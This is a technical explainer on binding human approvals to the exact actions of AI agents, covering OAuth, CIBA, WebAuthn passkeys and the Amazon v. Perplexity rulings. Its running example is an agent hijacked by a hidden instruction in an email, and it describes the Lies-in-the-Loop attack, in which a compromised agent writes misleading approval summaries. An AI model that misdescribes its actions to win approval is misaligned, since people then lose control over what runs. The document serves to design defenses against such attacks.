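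They also want the credential to describe the agent's limitations. In one example, a physician's agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent can't process video, so it ignores a recorded assessment and makes a diagnosis from the text alone. It adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording. Similarly, a refund service might hold large refunds requested by any agent that reads customers' email. That would help guard against request B, but it would also delay legitimate refunds.

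But requests A and B carry the same token, and every claim in it was true both times. If the agent used its one-hour token once a second, it could make 3,600 calls after Maria consented once. At £40 each, the refunds would total £144,000.

A shorter lifetime doesn't change this much. Jones and colleagues give an example of an exchanged token that lasts one minute, which would allow 60 calls at the same rate. The agent program could then keep exchanging its original token for new ones, without asking Maria, until the original expired.

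The gateway can't detect that nobody at the shop wanted request B. For that, the authorization request would have to describe the refund itself, which a scope like `refunds:issue` doesn't do. Maria arguably did authorize request B, since she agreed to let the agent issue refunds and request B is a refund. Similarly, a manager who lets a clerk issue refunds accepts responsibility for many that the manager will never see. This is a fair argument about who should bear the loss, and the shop may well decide that it should.

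### Amazon v. Perplexity

Maria's employer owns the refund API and wants her agent to use it. By contrast, the AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Customers have given permission by asking for this, but Amazon objects.

Amazon sued in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms of service. In Jones and colleagues' terms, this looks like impersonation, because the assistant works through the customer's own browser and Amazon receives no token with an `act` claim showing that an agent is involved.

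On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban while the case continues) against Perplexity. The court thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through this access. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, soon put the ban on hold. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned it.

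The appeals court concluded from how the software works that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

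The court held that Perplexity probably wasn't the party that needed permission under this law, not that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Under the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks what this means for the users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

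The ruling is compatible with RFC 8693, which treats an agent as an actor with an identity separate from the user's. The court was deciding who is legally responsible for access under one statute, while a token records which software is using whose authority. A shop can therefore log Maria's agent as a separate actor and still regard it as her tool.

Both sides have a reasonable case on whether a service should be able to refuse shopping agents. Amazon compares the agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they don't look at its advertising. The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing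 and its evidence of harm weak.

In practice, OAuth gives the service a veto. Amazon would run the authorization server for its own API, so it could decline to register Perplexity as a client, and Perplexity then couldn't get a token even with a customer's consent. This gives agent makers a reason to avoid delegation tokens where they expect the service to object, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

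Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

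The case is now back in the district court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reported that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The appeals court's reasoning could make it very important whether Perplexity's own servers contact Amazon when customers use those devices. None of the rulings so far requires Amazon to admit an agent because a customer has authorized it.

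## Approval of one specific action

To refuse request B, the shop needs a record of which refund Maria agreed to, in a form the gateway can compare with the request. An approval is a person's recorded agreement to one fully described action. Action binding ties the approval to the exact details of that action, so changing any of them makes the approval invalid.

Consent to a scope leaves the agent to fill in details later, as Maria's consent that morning did with the order, the amount and the destination. An approval specifies all of these in advance. Her chat instruction to refund £40 on order 1183 comes closer, but it still isn't an approval in this sense, because it didn't say where the money should go and only the agent program received it. The drawback of this check is therefore that Maria has to say yes a second time, somewhere the shop can record it.

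### The precedent in payments

Banks had this problem long before AI agents existed. Malware on a customer's computer can wait until the customer signs in, then change the destination of a transfer while the screen still shows the intended one. A one-time code that proves only that the customer is present will also authorize the altered transfer.

European law therefore requires a code that covers the payment itself. The rule is Article 5, on "dynamic linking", in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017). The regulation sets technical standards under PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive. Where a payment provider applies strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof such as a phone and a PIN, it must also meet four requirements:

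1. The payer learns the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The UK has its own version, in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* from the FCA, the country's financial regulator. Both versions govern payment providers and the people who pay through them, so neither covers how a shop runs its refund API. But the same idea applies easily to refunds. If Maria had a code that was valid only for sending £40 to the customer's card, the agent couldn't use it for request B.

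Payments are an easy case because the amount and the payee determine most of what the payer can lose. Deleting a database involves neither, so somebody has to decide which details matter for each kind of action. Even "payee" needs interpretation. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, asks whether the authentication code may cover just a "meaningful part" of the payee's identifier. If the code covered only the last four digits of an account number, about one account in 10,000 would match, and a thief could search for one.

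### Describing the refund

A scope can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", which is one of the opening examples in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell). This standard, RFC 9396, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, in which the client describes what it wants as structured data. For Maria's refund, the agent program might send this:

```json
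[
  {
    "type": "https://shop.example/refund",
    "locations": ["https://refunds.shop.example"],
    "actions": ["issue"],
    "order": "1183",
    "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "40.00" },
    "destination": "original_card"
  }
]
```

Only `type` is required, and it determines which other fields the description can have. The standard provides `locations` and `actions`, and the shop would define the rest. The authorization server must refuse a description with an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field. If the server ignored fields it didn't recognize, an agent could add one that the consent screen didn't show but the refund service acted on.

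The server prompts Maria to consent to these details and then issues an access token that carries them. Unlike the token with the `refunds:issue` scope, this one lets the gateway distinguish between the two requests. The gateway compares the details in the token with those in the request. They match for request A. For request B, the token authorises £40 to the original card, but the request is for £400 to another account, so the gateway refuses it.

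The standard leaves each API to decide how to compare requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that no general method could work because the meaning of the fields varies. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another. They advise servers not to rely on simple comparison in most cases. For a single refund, though, the gateway can require an exact match, so it doesn't need to work out whether one request covers more than another. At worst, it refuses a harmless request because someone wrote the same thing differently.

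In the ordinary code flow, the details also pass through Maria's browser, where she or a program on her computer could change them. Clients that need to prevent this have to sign the request or send the details straight to the server beforehand.

### Binding the yes to the refund

The shop can use an action digest, a short hash computed from the standardized description, to refer to the approved refund in a log, a signature or a message to another company without copying the customer's details each time. The binding then takes four steps.

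1. Standardize the description. Two programs can write the same JSON with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and the hashes would differ. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines one form. It sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them, and fixes one way to write each number and string.
2. Hash the result. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits.
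3. Show Maria the description. If she says yes, store the description, its digest, her identity and the time.
4. Execute the stored action.

After step 1, the descriptions of requests A and B look like this, assuming that request B also cites order 1183:

```
A: [{"actions":["issue"],"amount":{"currency":"GBP","value":"40.00"},"destination":"original_card","locations":["https://refunds.shop.example"],"order":"1183","type":"https://shop.example/refund"}]

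B: [{"actions":["issue"],"amount":{"currency":"GBP","value":"400.00"},"destination":"account_7731","locations":["https://refunds.shop.example"],"order":"1183","type":"https://shop.example/refund"}]
```

Changing one character of a description produces an unrelated digest, and finding a second description with the same digest as A is infeasible in practice. So when the agent presents Maria's approval of A with request B, the gateway computes the digest of B, finds that it differs from the stored one and refuses the request.

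Canonicalization doesn't interpret text values, so a refund of "40" has a different digest from a refund of "40.00". The shop should use one format for amounts, or its gateway will refuse some refunds that Maria approved.

Step 4 avoids this comparison. After Maria approves, the agent sends only the approval's reference number. The shop's code then reads the details from the record and calls the refund service. Vuppala's example in Biometric Update works the same way. An employee called Emily wants to view a dashboard, and after the approver signs off, a separate service takes the account, the dashboard and the level of access from the stored record, "not from anything the agent says."

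Executing a resubmitted request is riskier than executing the stored copy because two programs can read the same text differently. Suppose the agent sends JSON with two `amount` fields, the first for £40 and the second for £400. If the gateway's code uses the first and the refund service uses the second, the digest matches and the customer gets £400. A gateway can reject duplicate fields, but a shop that runs the stored copy doesn't have to anticipate every such trick.

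A hijacked agent can still ask for a new approval of request B. Maria would see a £400 refund to an account she doesn't know and would probably refuse, though the binding doesn't ensure that she reads the screen. It does prevent anyone from using her approval of £40 to move the £400.

The gateway has to require an approval for every refund that needs one, even when the agent also holds a valid token with the broad scope. Otherwise, the agent can avoid the check. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026) describes two such gaps in agent software for TYPO3, a system for managing websites. The software compared the digest of the reviewed call in one interface, but a second interface didn't supply a digest. And when the software failed to save the record of an approval, it only logged a warning, so a destructive call could still run with no record of who had approved it.

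A digest is also useful after the agent has acted. Toraman (2026) points out that people usually have to trust an intermediary's bookkeeping to connect an approval record with what the agent later did. *NOA Action Digest*, Toraman's individual Internet draft, defines a digest that anyone with the authorization record can recompute. An auditor could then check that the refund in the payment log was the one Maria approved, without relying on the agent's account.

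### Asking Maria on her phone

The shop still needs a way to reach Maria while the agent is working, possibly when she isn't looking at the agent's window. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify one, known as CIBA. They had bank tellers, call centres and shop payment terminals in mind, where the device that starts a request may not belong to the user. With Maria's agent it would go like this:

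1. The agent program authenticates itself to the authorization server and asks it to contact Maria, whom it identifies by, say, her email address.
2. The server replies at once with a reference number. In the background, it contacts Maria's phone.
3. Maria authenticates herself on the phone and allows or refuses the request.
4. The agent program collects the access token, for example by asking the server every few seconds whether it is ready.

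The agent program can include a binding message, a short text that appears on both the phone and the device that started the request. The example in the specification is "W4SCT". When a customer pays at a terminal, the terminal shows the code and the customer checks that the phone shows the same one.

The code guards against an attack described in *Financial-grade API* (Tonge, Heenan and colleagues, 2019), a draft profile of CIBA for financial services. A fraudster starts a request in a customer's name at the same moment as the customer starts a genuine one. If both requests ask for similar access, the customer can tell them apart only by comparing the codes. A match shows that the phone and the terminal are dealing with the same request, but the check works only if the customer actually compares the codes.

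But matching codes don't show what the request will do. After the agent reads the hidden line in the email, the model can write in the chat, "Please approve the £40 refund on your phone, code W4SCT." Maria's phone shows W4SCT and a prompt to let Refund Assistant issue refunds. The codes match because both belong to the same request, and when Maria approves, the agent gets a token that works for a £400 refund.

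A developer could put a description in the binding message instead. ConnectID, an Australian identity scheme, does something similar for sharing personal data. Its profile, ConnectID (2026), requires the message and uses it to state the purpose. But Auth0, a company that sells identity services, limits the message to 64 characters and allows only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks (*User Authorization with CIBA*), so Maria's phone couldn't show a pound sign. The agent program also supplies the message itself, and nothing in CIBA compares the text with the API call that follows.

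CIBA requests can also carry `authorization_details`, which are a better place for the description. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* combines the two standards for agents. The agent's backend sends the transaction details. In the Auth0 documentation, the phone then retrieves them and shows them to the user, for example as "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp".

The agent's side writes these details too, but a gateway can enforce them. If the agent understates the refund as £40, Maria sees £40, the token permits £40, and a request for £400 fails, so the attacker gains nothing from the lie. A lie in the binding message is useful to the attacker because no gateway checks that message.

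So whether Maria's screen and the gateway use the same details matters more than who writes them. Auth0 makes the details optional, so a developer could build an approval step in which the phone shows only a message and the token allows any refund. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each deployment decide how to display the details, so a poorly designed screen could omit the destination. The shop might also define a free-text field for the reason, in which the agent could write "replacement payment, agreed with your manager". The gateway can't check a reason, so the screen should either leave it out or label it as the agent's own words.

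### Confirmation inside the agent's window

Many agents already ask for approval in a chat box before they act, and continue when the user clicks "Allow". It would be convenient if the shop could accept that click.

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues forbids an agent from treating a user's confirmation in the agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to be bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server, so the agent should turn it into an OAuth step, such as a CIBA request to the user's phone, before using a protected service. The authorization server makes the final decision.

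The rule makes sense because the gateway can't detect the box or the click. It could only receive the agent program's report that Maria clicked, and a faulty or compromised program could send the same report when she hadn't. Vuppala writes that a record of confirmation means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button. The local box is still useful because it can stop a mistake before the agent contacts the server, but another company has no reason to rely on it.

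In the individual draft *EP Authorization Receipts*, Schrock (2026) tries to make the confirmation itself more useful to outsiders. The person signs a description of the exact action, and the authorization server may check the signature and tie it to the token it issues. Schrock calls the result evidence and leaves the decision with the server, as Kasselman and colleagues do.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits agents imperfectly. Only the client can start the flow, which "doesn't map well" to cases where the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. Suppose the agent submits a refund, and the refund service finds that the customer has already had two this month, so a person must review it. The service can specify what the approval should cover, but it can't start a CIBA request. It has to reject the call, and the agent may not understand why.

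*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error code for this, `insufficient_authorization_details`. The service rejects the call and returns a description of what the client must get authorized, in the format of Rich Authorization Requests. The agent passes the description to the authorization server, Maria decides, and the agent tries again. Another advantage is that the refund service writes the description and is less likely than the agent to misuse its own fields. The agent could alter the description before passing it on, so the gateway still has to compare the token with the final request. The proposal is an individual draft, which Zehavi revised in June.

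### When the agent writes the description

Coding agents show what can happen when nothing ensures that a command matches its description. They usually run on a developer's own machine and ask permission before they execute a command, but the agent often writes the text in the approval box. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which the security company Checkmarx published in 2025. An attacker who controls the agent, perhaps through prompt injection, has it write a harmless-looking summary or push the dangerous part of the command out of view. In Weng's example, the box shows "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command downloads and runs a program from the internet.

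Weng calls the missing property consent integrity, and defines it by four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description, and works from the action itself.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, access to passwords or irreversible deletion, even if the agent has disguised them.
3. The agent can't draw over the description or answer in the person's place.
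4. No other action can run under the approval.

The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, whose screens show the transaction that the device is about to sign. Weng notes that a wallet's screen is separate from the suspect software, whereas an agent normally writes the text that the person reads. Weng also notes that a transaction is easier to put into words than a shell command, which may be encoded or may run a script whose contents don't appear in the command.

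Weng weakens the second condition because no program can decode every command. The trusted program reports what it can establish about an action and marks the rest as uninspectable. It never presents an action as safe merely because it could not decode it. To meet the fourth condition, the program binds each approval to a hash of the action in standard form, much like Maria's digest.

Weng built the command analyser and the hash checker in about 500 lines of code. In three trials, the prototype blocked a command that someone had swapped in after the approval. It is still a partly built design rather than a finished defence, because it relies on the agent being unable to bypass it and on the display being safe from tampering.

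The measurements show how hard the second condition is to meet. Weng ran the analyser on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools. It flagged 90% of them, but identified a specific danger in only 405 and marked the other 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 10% passed without a prompt, all through tools on the prototype's trust list. On 28,798 examples of normal use from a second catalogue, it would have interrupted the user for 95.9%. A shorter trust list would let fewer attacks through but cause more interruptions. Weng argues that a program which only inspects commands at the point of execution can't avoid this trade-off.

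Requests are easier to assess at a gateway in front of a refund API, because each one already specifies an order, an amount and a destination, and the API may have a dozen operations, compared with thousands of tools on a Unix machine. Weng's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often Maria's shop would have to interrupt her. They apply better to an API that accepts database queries or code, because the gateway would again have to determine what the query or code will do.

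A web browser lies somewhere in between. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that click and type on web pages. The browser works out from the page's structure what a click will really do, and shows it in a part of the window that the page can't alter. It checks the action again when sending it, in case the page has changed since the user approved. The paper goes further than Weng's work by including tests in a working browser with several live models.

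Adding more approvers doesn't protect against a false description. Microsoft (2026) lists "approval workflows with quorum logic" among the features of its open-source toolkit for securing agents, as a defence against the abuse of people's trust in agents. A quorum requires several people to agree, which would help when Maria is tired, careless or committing the fraud herself. But if she and her manager both read a summary the agent wrote, they can both approve the wrong thing.

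### Identical calls with different effects

So far the digest has represented the action. This doesn't work for some calls, because the same call can do different things at different times.

Netresearch's *An approval binds to the state the preview showed* (2026) describes a real case from the TYPO3 agent software. One of the agent's tools adds a file to the end of a list, such as the images on a web page. The approver sees a preview of the list growing from two entries to three, with the new one last. If a colleague adds another image before the approval arrives, the approved call is still identical character for character and its digest matches, but the new image is now the fourth, in an arrangement that nobody looked at.

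The developers had earlier decided against checking for such changes. At the time, every write tool set an absolute value, and setting a title to "Winter sale" has the same result whatever the title was before. They noted that a tool making a relative change, such as appending or incrementing, would be a reason to reconsider, and they released such a tool ten days later.

Under the new rule, the software generates the preview again just before it executes the call and compares it with the one the approver saw. If the two differ, nothing runs, and the approver gets the new preview to decide on. When one approval covers several calls, the software checks them all before it runs any, since the first might otherwise take effect before the software found that the second's preview had changed. It compares only what the preview displayed, so a colleague's edit to a field that wasn't shown doesn't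 void the approval. On a page that changes often, the approver may have to review the same action more than once. The data could also still change between the second preview and the write. Only the service that holds the data can prevent this, by doing the check and the write as a single operation.

Maria's refund has the same weakness. The value `original_card` in her description means that the refund service looks up the card on the order. If someone replaces that card in the order record after Maria approves the refund, the digest still matches and the money goes to the new card. The shop can fix this by looking up the card before it asks her and putting the card's fixed internal identifier in the description. An operation like "refund the remaining balance" similarly needs its amount worked out before approval, because the balance can change before the refund is made.

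The description must identify the operation as well as its arguments. An open-source approval record published on the software documentation site docs.rs stores the agent's identifier, the server, the tool name and a SHA-256 digest of the arguments in canonical form. For the shop, a complete description would contain roughly the following.

| Detail | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The service and the operation | The agent uses the same arguments with a different command |
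| The agent | A different agent uses the approval |
| The person whose authority the agent is using | The agent uses Maria's approval under a colleague's name |
| Every argument, including default values | The refund service fills in something Maria never saw |
| Fixed identifiers in place of references | `original_card` comes to mean another card |
| Any current value that affects the result | "The remaining balance" grows from £40 to £400 |

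The description should leave out facts that affect whether the refund may happen at the moment of execution but not what it does. For example, the shop may have used up its refund budget for the day, or a manager may have suspended all agents. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual draft, makes it a separate decision whether an exact action may run now, given budgets, the status of approvals and an emergency stop. Maria doesn't need to approve the state of the budget, but the shop has to check it just before execution. The shop also has to settle at execution whether one approval can pay out twice, because a second identical refund has the same digest as the first.

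### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A complete and accurate description of one action can still mislead. Suppose the agent asks Maria to let it copy the addresses of customers with damaged parcels into a folder, and she agrees. An hour later it asks to make that folder readable by anyone with the link, so that the courier can see some photographs, and she agrees again. Both descriptions were accurate, but the two actions together publish the customers' addresses.

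*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies how people approve a single agent action when its effect depends on earlier ones. A full log of the agent's actions contains the information a reviewer needs, but the reviewer has to piece it together. The study tested a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which first shows what the pending action would cause in combination with the earlier ones. The ledger relies on trusted software that tracks where data came from. Reviewers showed better understanding, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions with the ledger than with a log containing the same evidence, though the sample was too small to be sure about the difference in approvals.

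Making approval screens more informative can't fully make up for showing too many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners with a follow-up survey, found that how closely people watch an agent depends partly on how risky the task feels and partly on time and fatigue. The practitioners also cared about things that a permission doesn't cover, such as whether the action was what they had wanted and whether they could undo it. A shop could use these findings to decide when to ask for approval. A £400 transfer to an unfamiliar account is hard to reverse and deserves Maria's full attention. If she also has to approve forty small refunds to the original cards every day, she may be pressing "Allow" out of habit by the time the £400 request appears.

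## Evidence that a person gave the approval

The shop's record for request A contains the refund's details, their digest, the time and Maria's name. The name is the weakest entry because the record doesn't yet show that she gave the approval. Her agent may run on the same computer, where it can read the screen and press buttons.

A log entry that reads "approved by user" could mean any of five things.

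| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched a device | A flag in the device's signature | Who touched it |
| The device verified its enrolled user | A second flag in the same signature | Which person, if several can unlock the device |
| A living person was present | A liveness test on a sample from a trustworthy camera or sensor | Who the person was, and what they were doing |
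| The person saw this action | A display that trusted code built from the action | Whether the person read it |
| The person meant to approve it | A deliberate gesture in response to that display | Whether the person understood it and acted freely |

Gervais's October 2026 opinion piece, *What proof of human presence must mean*, gives the example of an agent about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches a biometric sample to an employee and labels the transfer human-approved. The match doesn't establish that the employee was present at the time or agreed to send this file to this adviser.

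A later claim in the table doesn't imply the earlier ones. For example, a camera can establish that a living person is present even if that person is a stranger and nobody has touched anything.

### How a passkey signs a refund

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a person can use instead of a password. Passkeys are based on *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the web standards consortium W3C that is usually called WebAuthn. Level 3 of the standard became a full Recommendation on 25 August. The private key stays with an authenticator, which may be a phone, a USB security key or part of a laptop, and the website stores the public key. Each passkey works only for the website that registered it.

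When Maria signs in with a passkey, the server sends a challenge, normally some random bytes, and her authenticator signs it. Because the server chooses the challenge, it can build one from the action digest. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, do this in a protocol for agents that need to use passwords and keys. In outline, the calculation is:

```
challenge   = SHA-256(label || r || action digest)
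client data = {type, challenge, origin}
signature   = Sign(authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))
```

The symbol `||` joins two pieces of data. The label marks the signature's purpose, and `r` is a random number for this approval only. For Maria's £40 refund, the steps are:

1. The server stores the description of the refund, computes its digest and derives the challenge.
2. Maria opens the shop's approval page on her phone, and the page shows her the refund.
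3. She presses "Approve". The phone's browser puts the challenge and the page's address (its origin) into the client data, hashes the client data and passes the hash to the authenticator.
4. The authenticator checks her fingerprint, adds its own data and signs.
5. The server rebuilds the challenge from the stored refund and compares it with the one in the client data. It also checks the origin, the flags and the signature.

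If the agent presents this signature with request B, the challenge the server builds from the £400 refund doesn't match the signed one, so the server refuses the request.

An approval record without a signature can link an approval to a specific refund, but anyone who relies on the record has to trust the shop's database. If Maria signs the record, an auditor with her public key can check the signature too, and an employee who edits the database can't forge it.

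### The authenticator doesn't display what it signs

W3C describes the signature as a statement by the authenticator that its user agreed to a particular transaction, such as a login or a purchase. This overstates what the authenticator can confirm, because it receives only a hash of the client data and can't determine from the hash whether Maria is refunding £40 or £400. The browser sends only the hash to save bandwidth and processing.

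The authenticator may have its own screen, but the prompt that WebAuthn requires is about using the passkey. If the authenticator has no screen, the browser shows the prompt. Either way, Maria could see the same fingerprint prompt for requests A and B. She learns about the refund only from the web page, and a signature over request B is still valid if the page showed her something else.

W3C defines user consent as agreeing to what a prompt asks, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The authenticator can detect the gesture that usually indicates consent, but not whether the person read the prompt.

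Two individual Internet drafts deal with this gap differently. IETF's *PSEA Token Profile* (2026) binds what the person signs to what the service executes, but leaves out of scope whether a compromised display showed the person something else. IETF's *OASNT* (2026) requires two digests in each approval, one of the action and one of the text the person read. If the shop kept the text, an auditor could use the second digest to later discover that the screen had left out the destination. But the digest comes from software, so the auditor still has to trust that the software displayed the text.

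### What the two flags mean

The authenticator data in a sign-in signature is at least 37 bytes long. It has 32 bytes for a hash of the website's domain, one for flags and four for a counter that helps detect copied authenticators. If Maria's passkey exists only on her phone, the flags byte after a successful fingerprint check is 00000101. The rightmost 1 is the user-presence flag, and the other 1 is the user-verification flag.

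User presence means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it. WebAuthn requires a user presence test for every sign-in signature. By definition the test can't recognize a fingerprint or check a PIN, so anyone who can reach a security key in Maria's laptop can pass it.

User verification means that the authenticator checked a PIN, a password or a biometric. It does this locally and sets a flag that shows only that the check succeeded. The shop never receives Maria's fingerprint and can't tell from the flag which method she used. For refunds, the shop should reject any signature without this flag.

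Even with the flag, the signature doesn't identify Maria personally. W3C notes that several people may enrol their fingerprints on one device or know its PIN. When a passkey has passed user verification twice, the shop can infer that the same user was there both times, but W3C's "same user" may be two people who share a device. The shop connects the signature to Maria because it linked this passkey to her account at enrolment. W3C tells websites not to count the flag as a separate factor the first time a passkey sets it, because they have no reason yet to trust the device's check.

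The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. The authenticator can be a separate, highly secure device or software inside the browser, and data from such software may be no more trustworthy than the browser's. When Maria enrols, the shop can tell these apart by asking for an attestation, a signed statement about the type of authenticator and how it protects its keys. A shop that issues security keys to its clerks could accept only the model it issues.

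### Liveness and intent

A liveness test looks for evidence that a face or other sample came from a living person at the moment of capture, rather than from a photograph or recording. Neither WebAuthn flag indicates whether such a test took place. The phone may run one as part of its face recognition, but it would set the same flag if Maria had typed a PIN.

The US rules are in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of NIST's current authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4. Tests of a biometric system should show that it accepts fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts with fake samples, so passing the system's check is good evidence but not proof. The service should also assess the sensor and its device, since a liveness test means little if the image didn't come from the camera. Gervais points out that NIST requires an alternative for people who can't or don't want to use biometrics.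 The shop therefore has to decide what someone may approve with a PIN alone.

Under NIST's separate rule on authentication intent, an authentication process demonstrates intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. The authenticator itself must establish this, and the aim is to make it harder for malware to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. Pressing a button on a security key or typing in a one-time code counts. A face scan may not, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. In that case the person must also do something explicit, such as tapping a button. The check must also be separate from unlocking the phone, with some exceptions for devices that an organization manages. If Maria unlocks her phone to read a message, the shop can't treat that as her approval of a refund.

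As Gervais notes, intent to authenticate isn't approval of a specific business action. A fingerprint in response to "Use your passkey for shop.example?" shows that Maria meant to use her passkey. The shop can infer that she meant to refund £40 only if the screen showed her the refund and the button was labelled with what it would do. Even then, she might have misunderstood or been coerced, and Gervais accepts that no process can rule out either.

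NIST has also stopped accepting phone prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing them. Users must now transfer the code from one device to the other, for instance by typing it or scanning a QR code. CIBA's binding message relies on the same kind of comparison. NIST's rule covers authentication, not refund approvals, but the reason for it applies to both.

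### Why the approval has to happen out of the agent's reach

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. The digest in the challenge satisfies the second condition. The first depends mostly on where Maria gives her answer.

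If the agent operates the browser that shows the approval page, a click there proves as little as a click in the agent's own chat box. A one-time code is no better if the program that generates it runs on the same computer, because the agent then also has the code, which security people would class as something Maria has.

A phone or a security key that needs a physical touch is much better. It has to be separate from the device the agent runs on, so if Maria's agent runs on her phone, the shop should use something else. This is harder to ensure with passkeys that synchronize between devices, because Maria may have created hers on the phone but could also have a copy on the laptop where the agent works. She would still have to provide her fingerprint or PIN on the laptop, but she would be relying on the agent's own machine to keep the agent and the passkey separate. The signature includes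 a flag that shows whether a passkey can synchronize, so the shop can accept those that can for small refunds and require a key that can't leave its device for large ones. NIST requires such a key at its highest level of assurance.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works roughly like Maria's example and analysed it with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that an action runs only if the person approved it first, under three assumptions:

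- The person decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the holder of the person's device can register the first passkey for that person.
- The page that asks for the signature shows the same action that it sends for signing.

The second assumption is enough to prove that Maria's authenticator signed the digest of the refund that ran. A shop can make that assumption reasonable by registering its clerks' passkeys in person. Proving that Maria approved the refund also requires the other two assumptions. They are about the approval page's code, which the shop can inspect, and how Maria reads, which cryptography can't help with.

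### Building the display from the action

A trusted display is a screen whose description of the action comes from code that the agent can't alter. Weng's first condition for consent integrity requires such a display, and requires the code to generate the description from the action itself.

Online payments already have a version of this in Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification that is still a Candidate Recommendation Draft. A shop's checkout page gives the payment details to the browser, which shows them to the customer in its own window. The customer confirms with a passkey, and the signature covers the payment details as well as the challenge. According to Gervais, the customer's bank or other verifying party then checks that the signed details fit the transaction it expects. The specification covers the case where a merchant gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser,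 which the bank can detect by comparing the two.

The bank therefore has to trust the browser, but not the merchant's page. This is much better than an ordinary passkey prompt, but it covers only payments. Maria's shop couldn't use it to confirm that she wants to delete a customer's records. Yu and colleagues count it among the closest precedents for their own protocol, but note that such schemes assume a person deals directly with trusted software, whereas an agent sits between its user and that software.

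SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, changes what an approval does. In most designs, a gateway could carry out a refund at any time and checks for an approval first. In SUDP the credential for the refund service stays encrypted until Maria approves. A program called the custodian stores it, and the agent never receives it:

1. The agent proposes the refund. The custodian adds a random number and sends both to Maria's phone.
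2. An app on the phone shows her the full description.
3. She approves with one fingerprint. In that single step, her authenticator signs the challenge and also produces a secret value, from which the app derives a decryption key.
4. The app sends the signature and the key to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
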